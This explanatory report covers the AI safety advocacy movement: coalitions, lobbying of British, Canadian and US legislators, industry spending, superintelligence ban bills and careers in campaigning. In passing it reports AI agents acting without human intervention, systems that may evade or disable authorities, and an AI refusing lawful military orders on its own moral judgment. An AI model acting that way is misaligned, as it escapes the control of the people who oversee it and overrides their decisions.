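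A vague demand can also put off supporters. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) says he joined the San Francisco march in July because it asked the head of each major AI company for one precise promise, to pause if all the others credibly do. He says he would have stayed at home if the theme had been "AI BAD". He is only one person, but policy experts and AI company employees, whom the field also needs, may well feel the same.

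Partners on the left may also believe that AI is a scam, which a commenter under *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* says is the left's current view. People who think AI doesn't work have no reason to fear that it will become too powerful, though they might still want to stop it. The same commenter thinks that keeping away from the left harmed the field, because it allowed people who cared about safety to join AI companies and help them race. Another comment defends the movement's reluctance to side with the left.

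A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what the two camps disagree about. If campaigners working alone have a 2% chance of getting a law passed, and such a law has a 90% chance of covering catastrophic risk, their chance of success is 1.8%. If partners raise the chance of a law to 20% but lower the chance that it covers catastrophic risk to 15%, the chance of success is 3%. The alliance is then the better choice, unless the chance that the law covers catastrophic risk falls below 9%. McCoy evidently believes that the chance of winning alone is close to zero, while Leicht thinks that partners would push catastrophic risk out of the law almost completely.

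The calculation also treats a law that ignores catastrophe as harmless. The alliance would have made things worse if legislators passed such a law and then considered AI dealt with for several years, but it would have helped, even if the first law was weak, if they built up expertise and powers they could use later.

A lawsuit in November 2026 is the best evidence so far that partners will stand behind the more extreme concern. Irreplaceable's education fund, Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing and releasing new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are causing a public nuisance, and cite incidents in which AI agents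 acted without human intervention. They also quote industry warnings that AI could kill every human being. Heat Initiative's chief executive first raised chatbots that encourage suicide, and then systems that companies may not be able to control.

In a lawsuit, though, the partners can ask the court for everything at once, so they don't have to choose between their aims. That choice would be harder to avoid if Congress offered a strong child-safety law that didn't regulate the most powerful models. Campaigners could ask each partner in advance whether it would publicly call such a law inadequate, and put the answer in writing.

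Partner groups also need someone to coordinate them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, residents fighting a data centre and researchers studying superintelligence, and many people doubt they could agree on one goal. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, is trying to coordinate more than 50 organisations across four continents. Its working groups cover policy, campaign messages and cooperation among countries other than the United States and China. This may reduce duplicated effort, but the partners will still have to decide which demand to give up when they can't have them all.

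### Audiences that campaigners miss

China is the clearest case of an audience that independent campaigners can't reach. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* explains that the country has 539 billionaires but almost no money for independent work on AI safety. The 2016 Charity Law places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the government wants them to provide services rather than set the political agenda. Plenty of capable graduates would like to work on AI safety full-time, but outside a few posts and underfunded doctorates they can do so only as a hobby. A group that organised citizens to press the government would face much greater obstacles than a research institute. Anyone who wants a treaty between the United States and China therefore has to rely mostly on Chinese experts and officials.

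It is harder to say whether anyone reaches the public in the rest of Asia. The magazine Shaastra ran a feature for Indian readers on the movement against AI, but that can't replace a local organisation. English-language sources could easily miss a campaign in Hindi, Indonesian or Vietnamese.

Speakers of languages other than English are not a neglected audience overall, since PauseAI's chapters in France and Germany reach some of them, as did the French video that CeSIA advised on. In the United States, the walkout's partners included Make the Road States, which grew out of organising among immigrants, though it isn't clear how much of the campaign was in Spanish.

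The walkout's partners included several groups that organise young people, such as Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow, but none that was obviously for pensioners. This is an odd omission for a group that plans to make AI an election issue, because older people vote more often than students do. Seismic found that people over 65 responded most to messages about children and jobs. The evidence is slight, but it suggests that churches and grandparents' groups would be reasonable places to start.

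## How citizens' concern reaches legislators

Most people who worry about AI never mention it to a politician. For their worry to change a vote in a legislature, roughly five things have to happen:

1. A voter writes to her representative, calls or visits.
2. The representative's staff count the message along with others on the same subject.
3. The representative comes to believe that these voters will remember the issue at the next election.
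4. Enough colleagues take the same position that she won't look foolish or isolated.
5. She acts, for example by sponsoring a bill or voting for one.

Saskia Bricmont, the member of the European Parliament who told PauseAI that she agreed but needed more public support, was apparently stuck at the third step. Belgians elect her from a party list, and the next European election is in 2029. She can learn little from a letter sent in 2026 about how its writer will vote three years later, so PauseAI would have to keep people writing to her.

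Many campaigns never produce enough contacts from constituents for legislators' staff to count. PauseAI UK has perhaps 100 volunteers who reliably turn up, and Britain has 650 constituencies, so most MPs probably have none in theirs. The group hopes for 10,000 volunteers, or about 15 per constituency. Its director, Joseph Miller, puts the chance of reaching that number before AI transforms the economy at 20% if the group keeps its present staff, and about 50% if it has ten employees.

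Da Rui and Fournes base their approach on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that movements impress the powerful by displaying four things:

- worthiness, for example when respected people take part and behave soberly
- unity, when everyone makes the same demand
- numbers, in the street, on a petition or in a postbag
- commitment, when people give up time or comfort for the cause.

Critics object that many clumsy letters won't persuade anybody. Da Rui and Fournes reply that experts make the argument, while the letters only have to show that voters care. A representative who gets a letter knows that somebody took the time to work out whom to write to and what to say. But Da Rui and Fournes also recommend online tools that let a supporter send a message in a minute, and staff who recognise such a message know that its sender didn't make that effort. These tools increase numbers, but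 the messages show less commitment. Volunteers who visit in person show more commitment and, if they speak well, worthiness too.

Fournes explains the fourth step by comparing legislators to fund managers, drawing on his time in quantitative finance. A fund manager who holds the same positions as everyone else is safe even in a bad year. Similarly, a legislator who is alone in warning about superintelligence takes a risk that she wouldn't take as one of a hundred.

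### Experiments on contacting legislators

The effect of letters is hard to measure for the same reason as the effect of protests. Legislators who get many letters often represent people who already care about the subject. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators hear from constituents.

Daniel Bergan tested grassroots lobbying in New Hampshire with two public-interest groups that wanted a law on smoke-free workplaces. The groups' supporters emailed some legislators but not others. In his 2009 paper, *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, Bergan reported that the emails had a substantial effect on how legislators voted. However, a few emails stand out to a member of New Hampshire's lower house, who has hardly any staff and represents fewer than 3,500 people, compared with about 760,000 for a member of the US House.

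Bergan and Richard Cole tested phone calls in Michigan that asked constituents of randomly chosen state legislators to contact those legislators about an anti-bullying bill. They estimated in *Call Your Legislator* (2015) that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

That is a large effect, but Michigan has only 148 state legislators. If half were in each group and about 80% would have supported the bill anyway, differences of up to 13 points would often arise by chance. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by adjusting for party and other predictors of votes, but the true effect could still be much smaller than 12 points.

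Other experiments have had mixed results. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators voted more in line with local opinion than the rest. But Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer found no effect from lobbying in four experiments in two state legislatures.

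In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, randomly describing them as either local constituents or local donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the members were described as donors.

None of these experiments was about AI. If the Michigan effect held in the US House and constituents contacted all 435 members, a safety bill would gain about 52 votes. If the effect were a tenth as large, the bill would gain about five, enough to matter only in a close vote. Contact can't change votes on a bill that party leaders never bring to the floor, and so far they usually haven't brought bills on superintelligence to the floor.

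The New Mexico result may be the most useful to campaigners on AI. Eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, so a campaign could tell each legislator what her own voters think. This would not require marches, but it would cost more than a national poll because each district needs its own sample.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI works mainly on the fourth step. Its staff ask legislators for a meeting, explain the risk of extinction and ask them to sign a public statement. Later they ask signatories to speak out or propose laws. Its website also helps citizens write to their representatives. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* says two staff members attended most of the early British meetings, and 126 of the first 140 were with parliamentarians themselves, not just their aides.

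The British statement is milder than ControlAI's own goal because it doesn't call for a ban. It says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding rules on the most powerful AI.

By August 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. In March, Andrea Miotti reported in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), the total had been 279. The most recent figures for each country come from different dates:

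| Country | Briefed | Public supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Over 150 parliamentarians | Over 125 |
| Canada | More than 120 MPs and senators | More than 30 |
| United States | Over 100 members of Congress and staff | No comparable list |
| Germany | No separate figure | One shown in April 2026 |

The American figure is hard to compare with the others because ControlAI counts members of Congress together with their staff. It met 18 members in about nine months up to spring 2026. The German campaign was still at an early stage. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page listed only one supporter for it, Matthias David Mieves, and the English text still asked Canada, not Germany, to negotiate a treaty.

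*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* gives the fullest account of the British campaign. Its writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. The paper reports 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 32 were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and 93 were from Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses. About 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons, had therefore signed.

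Of the politicians who met ControlAI and didn't yet support the campaign, about 48.5% signed after the meeting. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, so at this rate the meetings produced at most about 80 signatures. At least 45 or so politicians must therefore have signed without being persuaded at a meeting.

Voters' emails explain few of the signatures obtained without a meeting. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which the writers estimate brought in 5 to 10 signatories, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. ControlAI says on its website that parliamentarians signed "in part" because they had received thousands of messages, but on this estimate the messages account for only 4–8% of signatories. The others who signed without a meeting may have responded to an email from ControlAI's staff or to a colleague. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits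 in the House of Lords, leads the campaign in London through ControlAI, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). She knows many parliamentarians, and the fourth step requires a colleague's example.

The estimate may understate the emails' effect, since some MPs may have agreed to a meeting because voters had written to them. ControlAI could test this by asking supporters to write to a random half of the MPs it hasn't yet approached, then inviting both halves to a briefing.

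A comparison of nine campaigns concludes that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate, with only about three full-time staff doing this work. This seems broadly right, but the result depends on the start date. The comparison covers 16 months from December 2024, while ControlAI says it began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024. Counting from September lowers the rate from 7.8 signatories a month to about 6.3.

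The comparison also mixes different kinds of politician. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, won the support of 87 MPs in about a year. It gained MPs' support about two and a half times as fast as ControlAI, but it had well-connected leaders and a popular demand.

The best example of voters getting a law passed is Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs asking for a climate law, and 412 MPs signed a motion supporting it. The government announced a bill after 18 months, and it became law two years later. Signing a motion is easy, and Friends of the Earth had more than 100 staff and a coalition of over 100 other groups. But the letters led the government to legislate, something ControlAI's list of signatories hasn't done.

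### The Canadian hearings

Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who used to work with Yoshua Bengio, did most of the campaign's work in Canada. According to ControlAI, he briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026. In just over nine months, the campaign reached more than 120 MPs and senators, over a quarter of the Canadian Parliament.

Two committees of the Canadian Senate and two of the House of Commons then heard evidence from ControlAI. In his House of Commons testimony, Connor Leahy asked Canada to prevent superintelligence from being developed on its soil and to seek an agreement that would also restrict precursors to superintelligence, such as AI systems that improve themselves. In the Senate, he warned of risks "up to and including human extinction".

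ControlAI says its work led to a series of these hearings. It clearly influenced who spoke, since several of its own people were witnesses, but it is less clear that the hearings depended on its work. One supporter of the campaign credits Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, with getting a study of AI regulation started. Both accounts could be true if Buteau briefed Thériault before he proposed the study. ControlAI could settle this by publishing the dates of the briefing, if there was one, and of the proposal.

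The head of CeSIA thinks the approach worked in Canada. He considers independent voices the most persuasive, but not all the witnesses there were independent of one another. Leahy and Gabriel Alfour appeared at the same House hearing. Alfour co-founded both ControlAI and Conjecture, a company Leahy used to run. A committee member who noticed the connection might have counted them as one source. Other witnesses at the hearings came from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, which are separate organisations with similar aims.

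On ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page for Canada, Martin Champoux signed on behalf of the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which won 22 seats in the 2025 election. If ControlAI counts all of those MPs, a single party's decision added most of its 30 or so Canadian supporters. This helps a campaign that wants votes, because a party can deliver many at once. But it is weaker evidence that 30 politicians have each understood the argument, and a new party leader could withdraw the support just as quickly.

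### PauseAI UK in Parliament

In August 2025 PauseAI UK published a letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which 63 British politicians accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. The UK's AI Security Institute had not been able to test Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model, before its release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

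That order of events is consistent with the letter having worked, but an article in *TIME* had drawn attention to the same failure, and the institute may itself have pressed Google. PauseAI UK can show that it gathered the signatures, which is respectable for a group run largely by one person at the time, but it can't show that they led Google to change its behaviour.

In October the group held a screening in Parliament of Michaël Trazzi's documentary about a Californian AI bill. When the critic who questioned PauseAI UK's attendance figures asked how many politicians came, Miller said two MPs and one member of the House of Lords, plus four or five staff. "A screening in Parliament" suggests a bigger event, but even this one could matter if one of the three politicians later proposed a law.

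In December MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, where they discuss subjects without deciding on laws. PauseAI UK proposed the debate, helped to organise it, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. Miller believed that three MPs, Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam, had used its notes. Comparing the notes with the official record of the speeches could test this.

Mohamed proposed one of PauseAI UK's amendments to a cybersecurity bill and asked for the group's advice when he had a chance to question ministers. Lake didn't propose the amendment, but he still answers the group's messages. ControlAI was briefing MPs during the same months, so neither group can claim all the credit for Parliament's growing interest.

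PauseAI UK kept its amendments modest. One would set up a way to tell the AI Security Institute about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. This wouldn't pause AI development, but it would help officials notice incidents, and a minister could accept it without opposing the whole industry. The group has also begun a campaign to make developers liable for harm their AI causes, because it thinks this is the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon.

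### Lobbyists on the other side

Legislators also hear from the companies. Official records list at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from October 2024 to December 2025. Google had 37 meetings at the technology department, while everyone outside the industry had 28 combined. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* warns that the comparison is not like for like, because ControlAI mostly approaches ordinary MPs and peers, whose meetings aren't on public record. But in Britain the government largely decides which bills Parliament has time to pass, so the companies are talking to the people with the most power over the result.

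Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, though much of this probably went to other subjects, such as tax and competition law. OpenAI's spending is a better guide to lobbying on AI. The company spent $2.99 million, up from $260,000 in 2023. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000, about a tenth as much. Public Citizen found that more than one in four federal lobbyists now work on AI, mostly for companies.

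The effect of companies' lobbying is as hard to prove as the effect of campaigners' lobbying. In October 2025 the Senate passed a measure that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to countries such as China. Negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it. The lobbying may have been the reason, but the White House also wanted to allow more chip sales to China.

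Companies sometimes lobby for rules. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI wrote to congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also supported industry-led standards and global standards, even if they slowed progress. Campaigners have reason to welcome this with some caution, since a company that helps write the rules will probably prefer ones it can easily meet.

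### Money in elections

Companies and their leaders can also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, has raised $125 million, much of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on races for state office. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, less than a sixth of what Leading the Future has raised. By one account, Public First Action wasn't allowed to use that money in the midterm campaigns.

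Alex Bores was Leading the Future's first target. As a member of New York's state assembly, he wrote the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful AI to have safety plans and report serious incidents. He then ran for Congress in Manhattan. The committee ran advertisements attacking him for his earlier work at Palantir, a data company whose customers include the immigration authorities.

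Leading the Future presumably chose this subject because Democratic voters in Manhattan care more about immigration enforcement than about AI. A committee that opposes AI rules therefore only needs other politicians to notice what happened to somebody who wrote them. It doesn't need to persuade anyone that the rules are bad. This reverses the third step, because the politician comes to believe that a donor will remember.

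Bores's primary couldn't show much about AI's effect on voters, whatever the result, because several well-known candidates competed in it and the committee's attacks brought him attention and sympathy. The attacks' effect on other legislators matters more. Researchers could check whether state legislators, especially those who planned to run for Congress, became less willing to sponsor AI safety bills after the attacks began.

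Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. AI probably had little to do with their win, since most voters named the economy or the state of democracy as the most important issue.

AI was more visible in local votes. American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them. Landes says voters mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These votes are the clearest case so far of citizens' concern becoming law, partly because voters didn't have to persuade a legislator and so skipped the last four steps. Superintelligence can't be banned this way, because a ban can't be passed town by town.

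### From speaking to legislating

The AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress on AI, runs a tracker that lists 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* uses the tracker to measure political will, but its author places most of these members near the bottom of his belief funnel. He counts only about three who push for safety even when it harms their own interests, and names Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders.

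Broader worry about AI is easier to find. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the office of Rep. Min, describes a meeting where House members raised concerns about sensitive government data, fake pornography and AI's energy use. One Republican, John McGuire, feared that an AI might stop the American military from using lethal force because the AI considered it immoral. Campaigners wouldn't count him as an ally just because he worried about an AI disobeying people. A tracker that counts certain phrases can't easily tell such concerns apart.

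Some of the legislators who spoke have also written bills. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed mandatory pre-release tests of the most advanced models for loss of control. In September 2026 Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

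Their bill would also stop companies from training or modifying any system that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, until the new department had staff and rules. This limit is low, since OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably exceeded it. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In November both versions of the bill were still in committee.

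ControlAI had some influence on the Sanders bill in the United States. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* reports that ControlAI advised on the bill, and Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group shared its own draft with offices of both parties. But that draft would allow other AI development to continue, while the Sanders bill would pause much of it, so the bill's ideas evidently didn't all come from ControlAI.

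Mynet expected the bill to fail because Republicans controlled Congress. They will lose that control in January, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* says Sanders plans to revive the bill then. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban to top the Democrats' agenda from the first day. But most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto from President Trump, who opposes such rules, takes two-thirds of both houses. A ban would therefore need many Republican votes, so Hawley matters more to campaigners than another Democrat would.

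On 8 September a British Labour MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence by what it could do, such as seriously damage national security by evading or disabling the authorities. Officials would not have to measure a system's intelligence, but they would have to judge what it could do before it was finished.

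More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. It also rejected a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. Earlier in the year, 11 MPs had backed an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, that would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. A bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law without the government's support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected Sobel's bill to make little progress after its next debate, due on 13 November.

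Campaigners and the summer's incidents may both have helped to bring about the bill, which came seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face break-in. But most of ControlAI's British supporters had signed by May. The total on its website was still "over 125" in late August, so the break-in doesn't seem to have produced a rush of new signatures, unless ControlAI was slow to update the page. The break-in may have done more to persuade existing supporters to go further and back a ban.

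No country has passed such a ban, and Congress has not passed any of these bills. New York's legislators did pass a law about catastrophic risk, the RAISE Act, but it requires plans and reports and doesn't limit what companies build. The bills in Congress will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them. How many of the 40 members then put their names to a bill would be a better measure of political will than how many more members start talking about superintelligence.

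## Jobs, training and ways in

Most people who campaign on AI risk are unpaid, and pay for similar jobs varies widely. PauseAI's *Communications Director* (2025) advertised a remote post at €40,000 to €60,000 a year. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a job with the same title in the San Francisco Bay Area at $140,000 to $175,000, with Evitable, a partner in the October walkout.

### What the jobs involve

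Seven kinds of job cover most public-facing work and the lobbying that goes with it. In a small group, one person may do several.

| Role | Main tasks | Typical employers | Useful background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community organiser | Recruits volunteers, trains local leaders, keeps groups going | PauseAI's chapters, Humans in Control, Irreplaceable | Union, community or election organising |
| Campaign manager | Sets strategy, builds coalitions, manages organisers | Irreplaceable, PauseAI's national chapters | Running an issue or election campaign |
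| Communications or press officer | Drafts messages, pitches stories to journalists, runs social media | Future of Life Institute, Evitable | Journalism, public relations, political press offices |
| Video producer or presenter | Turns research into films, builds an audience | 80,000 Hours, or grants and sponsors | Film, television or an existing online audience |
| Journalist | Investigates and reports independently | Newspapers and broadcasters | Reporting, or knowledge of AI |
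| Public speaker or educator | Gives talks, teaches courses, runs workshops | BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Awareness Project | Teaching, or expertise in AI |
| Legislative campaigner | Briefs politicians, negotiates amendments, follows bills | ControlAI, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Work in a legislature, lobbying or law |

Campaigns hire organisers mainly for organising experience rather than knowledge of AI. In its *Distributed Organizer* listing for the October walkout, Irreplaceable sought people with university contacts who could recruit student leaders, coach them by text and video call, and help when volunteers dropped out or administrators objected. The contract lasted six to eight weeks and paid about $18,000 at most.

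*Organizing Director* describes a permanent post at a new organisation for someone with at least ten years of organising experience who is willing to learn about AI policy. The employer is almost certainly Irreplaceable, which listed a job with that title in August 2026 and describes its team in the same words.

| Post | Employer | Advertised pay | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organising director | Almost certainly Irreplaceable | $150,000–175,000 | New York or San Francisco preferred | Summer 2026 |
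| Distributed organiser | Irreplaceable | $8,000–10,000 a month | Remote | Before October 2026 |
| Distributed organising manager | Humans in Control | $65,000–80,000 | Remote, United States | Spring 2026 |
| Community organiser, part-time | PauseAI | $38,100 | Britain | Undated |
| Special projects manager, communications | Probably the Future of Life Institute | $100,000–190,000 | Varies | Closed 2 October 2026 |
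| Communications post | Future of Life Institute | $75,000–115,000 | US West Coast preferred | Closed 20 March 2026 |
| Policy director, 12-month contract | PauseAI | €45,000–60,000 | London preferred | Undated |

The figures for PauseAI's organiser and Humans in Control's manager come from Effective Altruism's job board, where AI writes the summaries. The board gives the British salary in dollars, and it could be the full-time rate or what a part-timer would receive. The two communications posts come from PCDN's *Special Projects Manager, Communications Team* and a notice from the Future of Life Institute. Their benefits are nearly identical, so the first employer is probably also the institute. The last row comes from PauseAI's *Policy Director vacancy*.

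The Grassroots Engagement Director job at Humans in Control offered bonuses tied to the growth of the movement. That could tempt an organiser to count people who sign up but never attend events, unless the employer measures growth by attendance.

Pay for video work is harder to compare because many creators live on grants and sponsorship. 80,000 Hours' *Open positions to grow our podcast team* (2025) offered a salary that depended on skills, with London as the preferred location. The podcast is aimed at people who build and govern AI, so only part of a producer's work there would be public education. There are also a few paid openings for educators. BlueDot Impact, for example, was looking for people to lead courses on AI strategy and governance, who could work remotely.

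Legislative campaigners need patience, and the job probably doesn't suit anyone who would be unhappy with a weaker law than they first sought. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* gives an example from California. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill in February 2024 that would have required safety tests before release. Encode and the Secure AI Project helped to get it through the legislature, but the governor vetoed it that September. Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB-53, in January 2025 and dropped a requirement for outside audits to keep it from failing. The governor signed it in September 2025. After about a year and a half of work, the campaigners had won a law that makes large AI companies publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

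### How many openings there are

In a copy of its listings from June 2026, Effective Altruism's board showed these numbers of opportunities by the skill they called for:

| Skill | Opportunities |
|---|---|
| Communication | 272 |
| Research | 249 |
| Operations | 226 |
| Community building | 86 |
| Policy writing | 48 |
| Political and bureaucratic | 44 |

Communicators did not necessarily have more jobs to choose from than researchers, because one opportunity can have several labels, and a research job that involves writing may also count under communication. The board also covers global health and animal welfare, and includes courses and internships. Community building and political skills are closer to what campaigners do. Research had nearly three times as many listings as community building and nearly six times as many as political skills, but even these two categories contain many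 jobs unrelated to AI.

In August 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had 11 openings on the 80,000 Hours job board, and the research training programme MATS had seven. Irreplaceable listed three that month, only one of them for an organiser.

Beginners have the hardest time finding a job. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found that only 6% of the openings advertised by eight AI safety organisations had an entry-level title or asked for two years' experience or less, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Most of these organisations' jobs aren't in campaigning. Employers fill many senior jobs through their contacts without advertising them, so the share of all openings that suit beginners is probably lower than 6%.

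### From volunteering to a salary

PauseAI trains volunteers through its chapters and at conferences called PauseCon. The American organisation held its own PauseCon in Washington in 2026. Volunteers made placards, heard from organisers in states including Idaho and Alaska, practised lobbying, met congressional staff and protested outside the Capitol. One organiser said he had contacted his representative's office for weeks until he persuaded the staff. Another had talked to people queuing for a music festival, and several listeners planned to do the same.

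A MIRI employee who attended the conference in a personal capacity was impressed, but regretted getting so little practice at arranging meetings, which he thought was one of the hardest steps. PauseAI US's organising director had arranged them for at least 60 people. That was sensible for a short conference, but volunteers who want paid lobbying jobs will have to learn to arrange meetings themselves.

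Few volunteers can expect PauseAI itself to hire them. The international federation has less than $200,000 a year, enough for perhaps four people at the salaries it advertises. About 2,400 people a year apply to volunteer, so even if PauseAI replaced all four staff every year and hired only from these applicants, about one in 600 would get a job. The odds are better for those who want a job, because many applicants don't, but volunteering is more useful as a way to gain experience that another employer will recognise.

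Unpaid leadership roles are much easier to find. PauseAI US hoped in 2026 to grow from about 30 local groups to about 75, which would take at least 45 new leaders. It has also offered a volunteer summer internship, aimed partly at students.

### Fellowships for video-makers and journalists

Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, planned a three-month paid fellowship for 20 video creators. It justified the plan with an estimate that a dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing. The smaller Frame Fellowship followed, taking 11 people for eight weeks from January 2026. Its founder started it with Austin Chen, who had co-written the study of the cost and reach of AI safety videos.

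*The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, by Frame's founder, reports that the 11 were chosen from more than 150 applicants. They produced over 260 pieces of content with an estimated seven million views, or about 27,000 per piece. After the programme, 60% of them (six or seven people) received funding, contracts or partnerships from organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and BlueDot Impact, though a contract could be for a single video rather than lasting work. The founder was raising money for a second round at the time.

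Fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could mean automation at work rather than catastrophe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety when they arrived.

Effective Altruism's *The Frame Fellowship* promised flights, housing, meals and a stipend. Yet one accepted applicant asked donors on Manifund to pay for travel, accommodation and basic living costs. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so applicants should get the amount and payment date in writing before giving up a job or a flat.

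Frame's second round ran for ten weeks, from 7 September to 15 November 2026, with 14 fellows chosen from hundreds of applicants. *Meet the fellows* shows that at least half came from professional film, advertising or news. They included a video journalist who had worked for the BBC and CNN, a former CNBC correspondent and the founder of a Korean media company with over a million subscribers. Another fellow was a campaign strategist at Irreplaceable who had worked for the Sunrise Movement. Frame has become a way for experienced communicators to move into work on AI risk, and a beginner would have found it hard to compete with this group.

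Six of the 14 fellows were to work with host organisations, including Humans in Control, the Center for AI Safety and MATS, and each host is a likely next employer for its fellow. But the fellow at MATS was to attract more applicants to research training, so not everyone who trains as a communicator ends up addressing the public.

Journalists have a longer and better-paid route. The 2026 Tarbell Fellowship offered ten weeks of training, a week in the San Francisco area and nine months in a newsroom, from June 2026 to May 2027 (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*). Stipends were $60,000 to $80,000, or $90,000 to $110,000 for people with at least five years' experience. Earlier hosts include *The Guardian*, Bloomberg, *Time* and NBC News. Tarbell wants people who plan a career in journalism, so a campaigner who wants to use a newsroom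 for campaigning would be a poor fit.

### Training for advocates

Fewer programmes teach organising or lobbying than teach research. One advocate counted more than ten efforts to train researchers and none that led directly into advocacy. An organiser of the AI Safety Advocacy Fellowship, which covers grassroots work and contact with policymakers, replied that its first round had just finished, with "promising results". A new applicant would learn more from the number of participants who found jobs or started campaigns than from the organisers' impression.

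Some policy programmes also accept advocates:

- Successif runs a free 17-week course for people who already work in AI safety or policy and want to turn research into laws. Participants write an opinion article and can win money for it, according to Effective Altruism's *AI Policy Strategy Fellowship (2026)*.
- GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* welcomed people from communications and issue advocacy. GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute.

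Research training is much larger. Anthropic alone has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, while Frame has had 25 over two rounds. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* pays $18,000 to $24,000 for three months of full-time work. Kairos, which builds training programmes for AI safety, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. A small part of that could pay for a serious school for organisers if Kairos and its funder wanted one.

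People from unions, political parties and charities, like the founders of Irreplaceable, may not need such a school. They already know how to get people to come to a meeting, which takes longer to learn than the main arguments about AI.

### What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours published its review of advocacy careers in May 2026. It considers these careers often neglected, and recommends them only to people who are an especially good fit. It considers a job with a legislator or in government the best preparation, and one in public relations or communications the next best. It suggests that people with neither kind of experience consider first spending a year in such work, or in advocacy on another subject.

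This is good advice for future lobbyists but less helpful for community organisers, who would learn more from a tenants' campaign than from a legislator's office. The review recommends seven organisations, which include neither PauseAI nor ControlAI, though it encourages readers to volunteer with grassroots groups and mentions consumer boycotts with some approval.

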